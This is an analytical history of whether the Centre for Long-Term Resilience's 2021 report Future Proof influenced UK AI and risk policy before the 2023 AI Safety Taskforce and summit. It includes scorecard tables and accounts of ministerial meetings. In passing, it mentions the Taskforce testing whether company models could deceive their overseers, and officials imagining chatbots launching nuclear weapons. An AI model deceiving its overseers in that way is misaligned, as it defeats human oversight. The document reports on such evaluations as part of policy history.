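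Whittlestone and Clark used facial recognition as an example. In 2018, researchers on a project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems worked less well for some genders and skin types. The following year, the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. These were occasional audits, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously so that a regulator would notice when an update made a product worse.

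To track new capabilities, they suggested following published research and benchmarks, which are standard tests. Officials could count papers to see which fields were growing, then check whether benchmark scores were improving. They could also compare scores on an ordinary image-recognition test with those on a harder version full of misleading pictures. If only the ordinary score rose, the systems were becoming more capable but not more reliable.

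Tracking the use of computing power could give the government an earlier warning. Research had shown that language models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing power to train them. A government that knew who was using the most could therefore guess which companies would soon have the most capable systems, before those systems reached the public.

Whittlestone and Clark worried that a government would set up a measurement team that produced reports nobody used. They therefore recommended small pilot projects, each for a policy team that had asked for the information. They predicted that if governments did nothing, unpleasant surprises would lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

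The main limit of their proposal was how little access it gave governments. They said governments should test products on the market and should not seek inside information that an ordinary customer could not get, although they allowed for some confidential sharing about security threats. This made the plan easier for companies to accept, and it suited a period when AI developers published much of their research, but officials would have learned little about a model before its release. *The Closing Window* (2026) takes a much tougher line. It says developers must at least report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stocks of hardware, with legal protection for employees who speak out.

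### How people received the report

*Future Proof* got a warm reception from a fairly small audience. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) said leaders around the world should read it, and treated the Chief Risk Officer as its most important idea. Eighteen months later, Prospect's *The woman preparing the UK for extreme risks* (2022), a profile of Dannreuther, called it a "landmark report".

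Clifford may have been the report's most consequential early reader. In *TiB 168*, his newsletter the week after publication, he called the report "excellent" and said he had liked it enough to interview three of its authors. The interview, Thoughts in Between's *Future Proof* (2021), focused on biosecurity. At the end of August he devoted another long episode, Thoughts in Between's *Jess Whittlestone & Jack Clark* (2021), to the monitoring paper. So at least one person who helped shape the Taskforce knew these proposals well two years beforehand.

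Publicity for the report treated AI as secondary. The Future of Humanity Institute's press release listed six key recommendations, and the only one specifically about AI was more funding for safety research. It omitted the tracking team, the technical experts and the stress-testing. Belfield and Tildy Stokes, a consultant to CLTR, wrote a comment for the launch, *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*, which discussed pandemics before AI. This emphasis was sensible in June 2021, when most people who worried about catastrophes were thinking about viruses, but as a result a busy official could easily have remembered *Future Proof* as a report about biosecurity.

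### Comparison with the Taskforce

The proposals resemble what the government built in 2023, some more closely than others. This resemblance does not show whether the government had taken up any of them before then.

| Function | *Future Proof* (2021) | The Taskforce and its successor |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts | 16 specialists across departments | One central team, with just over 30 technical researchers by May 2024 |
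| Tracking AI | About six people following capabilities and their effects | Tests of the newest models, intended partly as an early warning |
| Testing | Mainly the state's own systems, especially in defence | AI companies' models, before and after release |
| International work | A treaty on risks to humanity's future and yearly meetings of chief risk officers | A world summit on AI safety |
| Rules for AI developers | None | None |

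*Future Proof* came closest to the Taskforce's plan in wanting the government to employ AI specialists, though it would have spread them across Whitehall. It described technical knowledge of AI as sorely lacking in government, which was still true when Hogarth arrived two years later. A central team was probably better for studying the most advanced models, since one or two specialists in each department could not have run demanding experiments. Leung, who had contributed to the report's AI section, later became the institute's chief technology officer.

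Tracking also carried over, at least as an aim. The UK government gave the AI Safety Institute the mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, and expected its tests to provide early warning of the worst risks. Whittlestone and Clark had used almost the same language in 2021. Computing power for researchers is another shared idea, and Hogarth (2023) reported that the Taskforce had helped establish the Isambard-AI supercomputer. But universities and companies wanted more computing power for their own reasons, so this overlap is weak evidence of a link to CLTR.

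Testing became the Taskforce's main work, but it matched the report's recommendations much less closely. Ord and colleagues had wanted friendly hackers to attack systems that the state was buying or running. The Taskforce wanted to know whether a private company's model could help someone build a weapon or could deceive the people in charge of it. This required the companies' cooperation, and Hogarth's team started from a promise of "deep model access", which went well beyond what Whittlestone and Clark had thought governments should ask for. By early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had begun testing advanced models before their release. *Future Proof* had recommended nothing equivalent, although some of its contributors may have come to support the idea by then.

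The three costed items in *Future Proof*'s AI chapter came to about £2.3 million a year, while the Taskforce started with £100 million. Some of that money was originally meant for using AI in public services, which *Future Proof* had not suggested.

*Future Proof* suggested that Britain begin its diplomacy with like-minded countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand and work toward a treaty on all risks to humanity's future. Sunak's summit instead included China, dealt only with AI and produced a declaration with no legal force.

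Future Proof was also more cautious about regulating AI than biology. It was prepared to back legal requirements for companies that make DNA, but did not propose that AI developers need a licence, report dangerous capabilities or submit their models for inspection. The government did not require any of this in 2023 either. Companies shared information voluntarily with the institute, which did not certify any model as safe.

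## How much of CLTR's advice had the government taken before the 2023 turn?

In the nearly two years between the publication of *Future Proof* and March 2023, the government published several documents on AI and national risk, some of which used language close to CLTR's. But most of the matching passages could have drawn on other sources, and ministers had created few of the posts and institutions that *Future Proof* asked for.

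### The Integrated Review

The earliest government commitment that matches *Future Proof*'s advice came three months before the report was published, so the report cannot have prompted it. In March 2021, the government published the Integrated Review, its strategy for security, defence and foreign policy. In it, ministers committed to building resilience to "low probability, catastrophic-impact events" and promised a national resilience strategy.

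Ord and his colleagues on *Future Proof* may still have contributed. In *Three lines of defence*, his earlier evidence to the Lords committee on risk, Ord argued that the coming review was an excellent chance to reform how the government handled extreme risks. He wanted a Deputy National Security Adviser to take charge of them, a role that *Future Proof* later gave to a Chief Risk Officer. He also told the committee that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million. According to the author notes in Ord and colleagues, he had advised the Prime Minister's office and the Cabinet Office. But the pandemic is probably enough to explain such a general phrase, since ministers had just spent a year dealing with COVID-19 and already knew that unlikely catastrophes happen.

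Better evidence comes from that July, when the Cabinet Office asked for views on the resilience strategy. Penny Mordaunt, the minister in charge, said in a speech that the government needed to follow the work of "organisations like the Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity" to understand humanity's prospects against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters. She got the name slightly wrong but clearly meant the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked. Ministers seldom name the researchers they listen to, so this is stronger evidence than a similar phrase would be, although she named Oxford and not CLTR. In a post on CLTR's website the same week, Ord and colleagues welcomed the speech and asked the government to embed extreme risks firmly in its forthcoming AI strategy.

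### The sentence about artificial general intelligence

In the UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, ministers wrote that they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, and a non-aligned system is one whose goals conflict with human ones.

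Ministers were more guarded earlier in the strategy. They noted that researchers had been making promises about AI since the 1950s, and that their fulfilment always seemed about 20 years away. They accepted that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but took the "firm stance" that the government should watch how the technology developed and take the possibility of AGI seriously. They would still focus first on systems that already existed.

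Ministers then promised that the Office for AI, the team responsible for AI policy at the time, would coordinate work across government on long-term AI risks, including evaluating the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. They also promised to monitor AI progress in a "more precise and timely" way, set up horizon scanning within six months, and work with researchers and the security agencies on preventing catastrophes.

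These commitments resemble the work Ord had proposed for a small AI unit in the business department. The unit would have covered safety research, progress tracking and technical expertise, with a shared pool of computing power as a possible project. Many people could have written a sentence about AGI, but officials are less likely to have arrived at the same combination of monitoring, expertise and infrastructure without hearing from someone in Ord's circle. The ideas were not exclusive to that circle, however.

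At least one admirer has credited *Future Proof* with the AGI sentence, without showing how the report led to it. The timing fits, since the report came out less than four months before the strategy. But ministers credited the AI Council, the government's panel of outside advisers, with a central role in gathering evidence. The council had called for a national AI strategy in January 2021, well before *Future Proof*.

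The footnotes do not support CLTR's case either, since none of the strategy's 54 notes cites CLTR or *Future Proof*. The AGI sentence has no footnote. For the earlier passage, the UK Government cited a 2016 article in *Technology Review* about existential risk from AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, and a paper on AI ethics by the intelligence agency GCHQ. An official who had read those three sources could have written the sentence without help from a think tank.

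However, officials do not cite advice they receive in conversation. The Office for AI published the strategy, and Whittlestone, who co-wrote the AI section of *Future Proof*, had advised that office. She is the most obvious link between the two documents, though she did not join CLTR until the following March.

Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh had good reason to claim credit for the strategy, but did not. They praised the government's leadership and asked ministers to fund the commitments in the coming spending review. In a 2022 paper, Ord, Mercer and colleagues described the strategy's sentence on AGI as the first of its kind from the government, again without saying they had prompted it. The researchers around *Future Proof* probably helped make AGI a respectable subject for the strategy's drafters, but nobody has shown that the report itself led to the sentence.

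Long-term safety and catastrophic risk were also a small part of the strategy. They accounted for two of the ten actions in the chapter on governing AI, and the other two chapters covered investment and spreading AI through the economy.

### The Lords report

Rees and his colleagues had lobbied for the House of Lords committee that published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* concluded that the NSRA was not rigorous enough to justify the government's confidence in it. The committee thought the assessment was biased against unlikely but very damaging risks and dealt badly with dangers that develop slowly. It also complained that the government kept its risk plans too secret for local responders and businesses to use.

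The committee recommended remedies close to *Future Proof*'s: a Government Chief Risk Officer, an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, and a yearly independent audit of the government's plans. That was a considerable success for the campaigners, but they were partly persuading people who already agreed with them. Rees and Browne, two of the committee's 12 members, had endorsed *Future Proof*, and Nelson, one of the witnesses, had contributed to it and sat on CLTR's board.

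The committee also heard from more than 80 other witnesses. Unlike Ord and colleagues, its members wanted the government to spend less effort forecasting particular disasters and more on being able to withstand any of them. *Future Proof* had proposed specialist units for AI, biology and other named risks. A government that followed the Lords closely might have improved its emergency planning without bringing in any AI experts.

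A Lords committee can only recommend, so its report does not count as the government taking CLTR's advice. But the committee did give the campaign's ideas another way to reach the government. Members read a restricted version of the NSRA and spoke privately once with Mordaunt and once with her successor to suggest changes to it.

### The Defence AI Strategy

CLTR's best-documented contribution to AI policy in this period was to the Ministry of Defence's 2022 strategy. In *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues reported that they had commented on parts of the ministry's earlier drafts and were helping it work out how to reduce the risks of military AI. Most of Whittlestone's co-authors were at CSER.

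They were especially pleased that the ministry had promised to consider "extreme and even existential risks". The promise begins with a commitment to "maintain a broad perspective on implications and threats", a phrase that also appears in the National AI Strategy, just below the sentence on AGI. The ministry's drafters therefore seem to have copied a line from the earlier strategy and added the part about extreme and existential risks. "Extreme risks" was CLTR's preferred term, and CLTR and its partners had seen drafts, so it is quite likely that one of them suggested the addition, though only the drafts could confirm it.

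Whittlestone and colleagues wrote in a post that many of the ministry's commitments "reflect our recommendations". That could mean that the ministry took their advice, or only that both sides agreed. Founders Pledge later told donors that the ministry had adopted many of CLTR's recommendations, but it linked to the same post as evidence, so its statement is not independent confirmation.

The Ministry of Defence rejected, or at least left out, most of the organisational changes CLTR had proposed. Whittlestone and colleagues were still asking it to consider the three lines model, hire specialists in AI safety, and set up an advisory panel on extreme risks from military AI. They worried that it planned to keep applying its existing safety rules, which were often inadequate for showing that a modern AI system was reliable. They asked for more detail on how it would choose which kind of AI to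 use for each task, because a simple statistical model that stays fixed after training poses very different problems from a system that continues to learn in the field. They also wanted clearer responsibility for safety. The ministry wrote in its strategy that there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence".

### The Resilience Framework

In early 2022, Ord and colleagues asked the government to use its resilience strategy to extend the NSRA well beyond its two-year horizon and to adopt the three lines of defence, which they said officials were already exploring. On AI, they wanted more technical experts and better tracking of progress.

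Officials took until December 2022 to finish and called the result a framework rather than a strategy. The chair of a parliamentary committee later asked James Ginns of CLTR and three other witnesses whether that meant the government had lowered its ambitions, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

In the framework, the UK Government created a Head of Resilience and described a new Resilience Directorate in the Cabinet Office. It promised Parliament an annual statement on risk and said that every risk, including catastrophic ones, would have a clear owner. But it kept the system of assigning each risk to one lead department, and described its plan to clarify responsibilities as "not a radical change".

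The Head of Resilience was a much weaker role than the Chief Risk Officer proposed in *Future Proof*. The new official would offer guidance, encourage good standards, and test plans, but would not "cut across the responsibilities of existing senior officials". *Future Proof* had intended the Chief Risk Officer to cut across those responsibilities.

Two days later, CLTR published its *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, in which Ginns and Dannreuther called the framework a welcome first step and listed six areas that needed more work. They thought the Head of Resilience might become something like a Chief Risk Officer, but only with real oversight powers and a second reporting line to the chair of an independent institute. They also wanted extreme risks from AI, climate and biology to be more prominent, as the Cabinet Office had intended when it began the work.

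### The NSRA's longer horizon

Under the framework, the government would also assess some risks in the NSRA over five years instead of two, the change that campaigners had pursued longest. This was a smaller advance than it looks, because for emerging risks it mostly restored the horizon that officials had shortened in 2019.

The longer horizon could have been especially useful for AI, but the government applied it only where appropriate and still wanted a robust estimate of each risk's likelihood. Nobody could give such an estimate for a disaster caused by AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued for a horizon of 15 to 25 years for slow-building catastrophic and existential risks, and suggested that these risks might need a separate register.

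Several groups could claim some credit. The Royal Academy of Engineering worked with the government on its review of the NSRA. The Lords had publicly criticised the short horizon and discussed the assessment privately with ministers. Hilton and Baylon had campaigned for a review since 2020 with CLTR's help, and by Hilton's own estimate there was about a one in three chance that the review would have happened anyway. If that is roughly right, CLTR and its allies probably affected national risk planning before 2023, though the change they helped win was modest.

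### The Future of Compute Review

The government had promised in the National AI Strategy to review Britain's needs for computing power, or compute. CLTR sent evidence in 2022 with academics and two people from Anthropic, including Jack Clark. The submission, *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022), called for more compute for academics, especially those working on AI safety and socially useful applications, and for the government to monitor how AI developers used compute.

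Whittlestone and colleagues argued that compute was the easiest part of AI development to oversee. A government can count chips much more easily than it can measure data, algorithms or talent, and a few companies supply and use most of the chips. The group proposed a tiered system, with closer attention to the projects that used the most compute.

In March 2023, an independent panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, published the UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023). The review found that Britain had only 1.3% of the world's computing capacity and none of the 25 most powerful systems. It recommended an AI Research Resource, to start that summer, followed by a much larger supercomputer.

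So CLTR got something close to its first request. But the panel was mainly interested in science and economic growth, and reports from the Government Office for Science and the Alan Turing Institute had already called for public investment. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also urged the panel to support academic research. CLTR was arguing for the same kind of change as universities and much of the technology industry, and the panel would very probably have recommended more computing power without CLTR's evidence.

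On monitoring, the panel recommended nothing. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review*, called this a missed opportunity and pointed out that the panel had given the new risks of large AI models one short paragraph. They suggested several ways to make up for it:

- researchers who wanted a large share of the national resource would accept outside scrutiny of their work
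- companies would report their largest training runs, at first in a voluntary pilot
- firms that sold very large amounts of compute would check who their customers were, as banks do
- academics would get access to the leading companies' models, as well as computers of their own

One of the signatories worked at OpenAI, so the idea was not obviously hostile to the industry. CLTR had made both requests to the same panel in the same document, and the panel accepted the popular one but did not take up the one that came mainly from specialists in AI governance. If CLTR had had real power over the outcome, it would probably have done better on the second request.

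### The March 2023 white paper

Ministers had promised a white paper on regulating AI for early 2022 but did not publish it until 29 March 2023, so CLTR had plenty of time to influence it. Whittlestone commented on the preceding policy paper in September 2022, in *Response to “Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI”*. She agreed with the Office for AI that a system's risks often depend on where people use it and that existing regulators had useful expertise, but set out problems with the approach. CLTR also gave evidence to two Commons committees later that year.

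In the white paper, the UK government kept the approach. It said a new central team would watch for AI risks across the economy, and gave existential risks from AGI as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks the team might assess.

This can be read as progress. The phrase resembles the one in the Integrated Review, which CLTR and its allies had welcomed, and risk planners use such language for many serious threats. In a response published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a researcher called the new function encouraging and offered to help with it. CLTR said in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023) that it was pleased with the white paper and particularly welcomed the suggestion that foundation models might need different rules.

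Still, the white paper is the strongest evidence that CLTR had not changed the government's priorities. Eighteen months after promising to take AGI seriously, ministers classed its worst outcome as improbable, though Ord had put the chance at about one in ten over a century. They also proposed no new duties for the companies trying to build AGI. Little had come of the government's promise to attend to technical expertise, either. DSIT apparently had no frontier AI researcher until Rajkumar joined in April, after the white paper came out.

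### Scorecard

The table compares CLTR's main requests on AI and risk management with the government's position at the end of March 2023. "Adopted" means that the government had done what CLTR asked, "partly adopted" means that it had promised or delivered a weaker version, and "ignored" means that it had done nothing recognisable. The ratings measure how closely government policy matched each request, regardless of who was responsible. CLTR and its allies did best when a request needed only a few sentences in an official document. When they asked for a new institution, the government usually gave them a smaller one or none.

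| Request | Rating | Position by March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover extreme risks in the AI strategy | Adopted | The strategy had a section on long-term risk and AGI |
| Track AI progress | Partly adopted | Ministers promised better monitoring in 2021 and a central risk function in 2023 |
| Bring AI specialists into government | Partly adopted | Ministers promised to evaluate the government's expertise |
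| Keep AI out of nuclear command | Partly adopted | The Ministry of Defence promised human political control of nuclear weapons, but did not rule out AI |
| Stress-test AI systems throughout their use | Partly adopted | The ministry promised new methods of testing military AI |
| Align the definition of autonomous weapons with other countries' | Ignored | The ministry had not adopted a shared definition |
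| Create a Defence Software Safety Authority | Ignored | The ministry relied on its existing safety bodies |
| Provide computing power for AI safety research | Partly adopted | The compute review recommended a resource for AI research in general |
| Fund technical AI safety research | Partly adopted | Ministers expected a general AI research programme to support safety |
| Monitor large-scale use of compute | Ignored | The compute review made no recommendation on it |
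| Lengthen the NSRA's horizon | Partly adopted | Five years for some risks, against the 15 to 25 that CLTR wanted for the slowest |
| Put extreme-risk units in departments | Ignored | Lead departments kept their existing role |
| Appoint a Chief Risk Officer | Partly adopted | The government created a Head of Resilience with weaker powers |
| Set up an independent extreme risks institute | Ignored | Ministers promised to report to Parliament themselves |
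| Rehearse disasters regularly | Partly adopted | The government promised to revive its national exercise programme |

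## Who and what changed the government's course in spring 2023?

Sunak announced a world summit on AI safety ten weeks after ministers published a white paper that classed the worst outcomes of AGI as improbable. He and his ministers made three decisions that spring. They created a taskforce in March and April, turned it towards safety in May and June, and chose to hold a summit, probably in late May. The Star traces today's AI Security Institute to one meeting, between Sunak and three chief executives in Downing Street on 24 May. Ministers had announced the taskforce before then, but the meeting explains the summit fairly well and the turn to safety partly.

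### Public warnings

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. According to *Preparing for Bletchley Park* (2023), a podcast episode from shortly before the summit, GPT-4 drew remarkable comments from people who had previously said little about the future of AI.

Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused.

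Hogarth made a similar case on 13 April in a Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He warned that AI companies were racing towards systems that could make humanity obsolete or destroy it, and he urged developers and politicians to slow down. He was an early investor in Anthropic and stood to gain from the race he was criticising, which made him harder to dismiss as an outsider who disliked technology.

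At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and began speaking publicly about the dangers of AI. On 30 May, an American non-profit called the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wrote that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement spread quickly, and UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023) quoted it to explain what the taskforce was for.

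Of these events, only ChatGPT's release came early enough to have prompted the taskforce. The government promised a taskforce in the Integrated Review Refresh, published on 13 March, one day before GPT-4 came out. The pause letter and Hogarth's essay came before the £100 million announcement, but ministers were still talking mostly about pilots and public services when they announced the money, so neither the letter nor the essay had visibly changed the plan by then.

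### Private warnings

Some people at the centre of government had heard much the same in private, a few of them years earlier. James Phillips, a neuroscientist, joined No 10 in 2020 after Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, advertised for "weirdos and misfits" with scientific skills. In The Spectator's *Mind games*, Phillips recalled that his team often spoke to AI researchers and became increasingly concerned. Researchers at the companies thought they were much closer to superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) than anyone was saying in public, and some were frightened of their own systems.

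Phillips had little success passing the concern on. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that when he warned a group of MPs in 2021 that whoever controlled an AI model could build their own politics into it, somebody asked him what AI was. Still, No 10 was evidently in direct contact with the companies' staff well before ChatGPT, so it did not need a think tank to tell it that some of the people building advanced AI were worried. Phillips's team might even be another source of the 2021 strategy's sentence on AGI.

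Dunn interviewed dozens of current and former officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, most of whom asked for anonymity. Dunn describes the role of Henry de Zoete, an entrepreneur who had worked with Cummings in government and with Sam Altman of OpenAI in Silicon Valley. De Zoete had also been digital director of Vote Leave, the main campaign for Brexit (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). When he arrived at No 10, he went to see Simon Case, then head of the civil service. Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently told the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing, and de Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing.

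The date of that briefing is uncertain. Dunn puts de Zoete's arrival in 2022, but the UK government's official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, dates his job as the Prime Minister's AI adviser to 2023 and 2024. He had sat on the Cabinet Office's board since 2020, however, and could have approached Case before he had the job. The date matters because a briefing in late 2022 might have helped to create the taskforce, while one in May 2023 could only have helped to change its purpose.

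Dunn also reports that Altman met Sunak in early 2023 and played him a deepfake, a convincing computer-generated imitation of a voice. If so, Sunak had met the head of OpenAI before the meeting on 24 May.

Hinton spoke to Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, shortly after ChatGPT came out. Officials had been imagining chatbots that went out of control and launched nuclear weapons. Hinton took that seriously but was more immediately worried about persuasion. According to someone who was there, he pointed out that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting", and that nobody thought Trump was superintelligent. If Dunn has the timing right, Burghart heard this months before Hinton went public with his concerns.

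These accounts rest largely on anonymous memories from three years later, so no single account should be given too much weight. But they agree that people at the companies were a main source of the alarm inside government, and that it reached Downing Street through personal contacts rather than published reports.

### Why ministers wanted a taskforce

The taskforce that ministers announced in March and April was mainly meant to give Britain AI capability of its own. Part of the reason was regret that Britain no longer owned DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, which Google had bought in 2014 for £400 million. In March, when ministers first promised the taskforce, *UK government should have intervened in DeepMind, says EF's Matt Clifford* (Warnock, 2023) reported Clifford's opinion that the state should have stepped in.

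Clifford's opinion mattered because, according to TIME, he helped design the taskforce that spring. He also had a reason more closely related to safety. Governments had developed nuclear weapons themselves, so officials could see from the inside how the work was going, whereas private companies were building frontier AI. Clifford told TIME that governments had protocols for communicating with each other, but until 2023 had nothing similar for OpenAI and Anthropic. He was on first-name terms with the companies' leaders and thought he could close that gap.

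He put a related argument in PoliticsHome before the summit, writing that governments had an obvious interest in understanding what AI systems could do but had lacked the skills and infrastructure. The argument applies equally to a government that wants to use AI and one that wants to test it, since both need to hire many of the same people. That probably made the later change of purpose much easier. Ministers could keep the budget and the promise of a powerful chair and give the staff a different job, without having to close one unit and open another.

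Clifford is also the most plausible link between *Future Proof* and the taskforce, because he had read the report in 2021 and liked it. But the reasons he gives have little to do with its recommendations. He talks about the government's weak connections to AI companies, and *Future Proof* had not proposed a way to get access to companies' models.

The other person close to the design was Rajkumar, the official whom Hogarth later credited. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) called him a leading figure behind both the summit and the Institute. UKTN also reported in August 2024 that he had spent two years advising the technology department and its predecessor. That would put him in Whitehall several months before the taskforce existed. However, the usual date for his arrival at DSIT is April 2023, a few weeks too late for him to have influenced the March announcement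 from inside the new department.

Whitehall's disorganisation may have made the idea of a new unit more attractive. After ChatGPT's release, officials competed for control of AI policy and the money that came with it. One person who was then in No 10 described the contest to Dunn as "tense". DSIT was weeks old, and for months many of its staff had no office, email address or equipment. Officials at the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's websites, thought that having a minister for AI was like having a minister for email. A new unit whose chair answered directly to the Prime Minister could avoid many of these problems.

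### The meeting on 24 May

By late May politicians elsewhere were talking about the same risks. Altman had just asked the US Congress for stronger regulation, and at the G7 summit in Hiroshima, from 19 to 21 May, Sunak and other leaders had called for "guardrails" on advanced AI, according to a timeline by Verdict. On 24 May, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to Downing Street together.

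Sunak and his officials sat on one side of the cabinet table, opposite the three chief executives and some of their advisers. Chloe Smith, standing in as Technology Secretary, also attended. Sunak and the chief executives said in a joint statement that day that they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats" (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023).

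Participants disagree about who brought the risks up. TIME's sources say that the group first had a polite conversation about opportunities for the British economy, and that Sunak then surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the dangers. Sunak remembers his visitors raising them. In *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons that he recorded in 2026 with Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, he said the three men had come to tell him that the technology was improving faster than even they had expected, and that political leaders needed to start preparing for new risks that would arrive during their time in office.

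If Sunak is right, the companies did much to set the government's priorities, but if TIME's sources are right, someone had already briefed him thoroughly, and de Zoete is the obvious candidate. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the visitors may have come prepared to discuss risk and still been surprised that a prime minister raised it first.

Sunak also has some interest in his version. He now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, and ACOBA, the official committee that vets former ministers' jobs, considered the Anthropic role in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025). He would have little reason to play down the foresight of a company that pays him. But his story has been consistent. He told The Star much the same thing, adding that the chief executives had spoken about jobs and national security.

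According to TIME, Sunak wanted to know why the three had signed a declaration that put AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. That can only be the extinction statement, which was published six days after the meeting, so its public release cannot have prompted the meeting. Sunak may have had advance notice of the statement, since people had to sign it before it was published. It is equally possible that the two people who spoke to TIME ran together events that happened within a week of each other.

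### From capability to safety

In the joint statement of 24 May, the chief executives who met Sunak agreed to work with the taskforce on advancing British AI and improving public services. The statement did not yet describe a safety taskforce, and only one of its sentences about the taskforce dealt with safety. Sunak also obtained a promise of access to new models at the meeting, but he did not announce it for almost three weeks.

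Sunak's public tone changed during those weeks. Around the end of May, the news report *Rishi Sunak races to tighten rules for AI* described him as scrambling to update a policy that industry figures already thought out of date. He and his officials were considering stricter regulation and an international agreement that could lead to a global regulator. Clifford told TalkTV that even the short-term risks were "pretty scary", since people could already use AI to create recipes for bioweapons or launch large cyberattacks. Newspapers presented the interview as a warning that AI could kill many people within two years, but Clifford objected that the headlines did not reflect his views, according to the IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns*.

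On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference in London that the pioneers of AI were warning of "the most extreme risks of all", and then announced the access deal. Hayward (2023), in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, noted the next day that Sunak sounded more wary of AI than he had in the spring. But his regulatory policy hardly changed. Sunak has since said that he wanted companies to submit their models for testing but did not want to pass any new law about AI. The taskforce let him respond to the danger while keeping the March white paper's light-touch approach to regulation.

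Hogarth's appointment followed six days later. In the government's announcement, ministers paired safety research with a promise to seize the "extraordinary opportunities" of AI. In an appeal to researchers, Hogarth said that the taskforce had "£100m to spend on AI safety", although ministers had not said that the whole budget was for safety. *UK Foundation Model Task Force* reproduced his appeal on a forum popular with effective altruists.

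Hogarth probably affected how far the taskforce changed course more than whether it did. He had published his views in a national newspaper two months earlier, so Sunak knew what kind of chair he was getting. The companies had also agreed to open their models to the taskforce before he arrived. But a chair from the software industry, for example, could easily have spent half the money on chatbots for the health service, and the taskforce's published terms in June 2023 would not have prevented it.

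Hogarth also had a practical argument for safety research that did not depend on believing AI could cause human extinction. Companies were spending $100 million on a single training run, he explained in TIME's *Ian Hogarth*, and Britain could not compete with that. The taskforce's entire budget would have paid for little more than one such run. Safety research was "much less capital-intensive", so a government could do something useful with the money it had. A minister who cared only about Britain's standing could have reached the same conclusion. The original plan for sovereign capability would probably have shrunk anyway once officials had examined the cost of building a frontier model.

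He sold his stake in Anthropic after taking the job, when the company was worth a tiny fraction of what it is now. In May 2026 he told The Star that this had been an "expensive" choice, but the right one.

Others wanted the government to go further. In June, Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, issued a joint report, *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023). James Phillips, one of its writers, had worked in No 10. The Tony Blair Institute, Blair's think tank, argued that Britain's institutions could not cope with the speed of technological change and that small improvements would not be enough.

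Blair and Hague wanted ministers to abolish the AI Council, the panel that had helped with the 2021 strategy, and to take advice from technical experts attached to the taskforce instead. They asked for a panel of outside specialists to answer regular questions about AI progress, and for a national research computer with 30,000 AI chips, according to *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, a summary of the report. They also wanted a much larger supercomputer by the end of 2023, three years ahead of the government's schedule.

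The report cannot have started the government's turn to safety, because Sunak had already met the chief executives and was about to appoint Hogarth. But it may have made the turn less risky politically. Labour was well placed to win the next election, and because Blair and Hague agreed, neither party had much reason to attack the taskforce.

### Why Sunak called a summit

Sunak describes the summit as his own idea. He says he thought about it on the night after the 24 May meeting and told his team the next morning, "We need to do something about this." Heads of government already met at the G7 and G20, but he wanted a separate forum for AI. Companies rather than states were developing the technology, so he also wanted the companies to attend, which was unusual for a summit of world leaders.

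By Sunak's account, officials were nervous because he was asking them to organise a global summit on a new subject in about six months, and some doubted they could do it. He promised to call other leaders himself. He got the most useful support from Joe Biden, whom he visited in Washington in early June. Biden told him that Britain was a good place for the first summit and promised to send the Vice President. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was also supportive from the start.

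TIME gives a different sequence, in which Sunak used the meeting to invite the three chief executives to a summit that Britain was already planning. The joint statement does not show which account is right, because it mentions international collaboration on AI safety and Britain being well placed to lead the discussion, but not a summit. Sunak announced one exactly two weeks later. That is very quick for an idea that nobody had considered before 24 May, so it seems more likely that his advisers had at least discussed the possibility. Sunak may remember the decision as happening when he personally made up his mind.

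De Zoete led the work on the summit inside No 10, according to his official biography. Clifford's formal role began only in August, and he has said he worked on the summit for ten weeks, followed by a two-week handover. In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, he gives most of the credit to Sunak. He thought much of what happened in 2023 came from the Prime Minister's belief that time to act was limited and that Britain was small and nimble enough to do so. It also helped that politicians could talk to Hassabis and his colleagues at DeepMind, who were in London.

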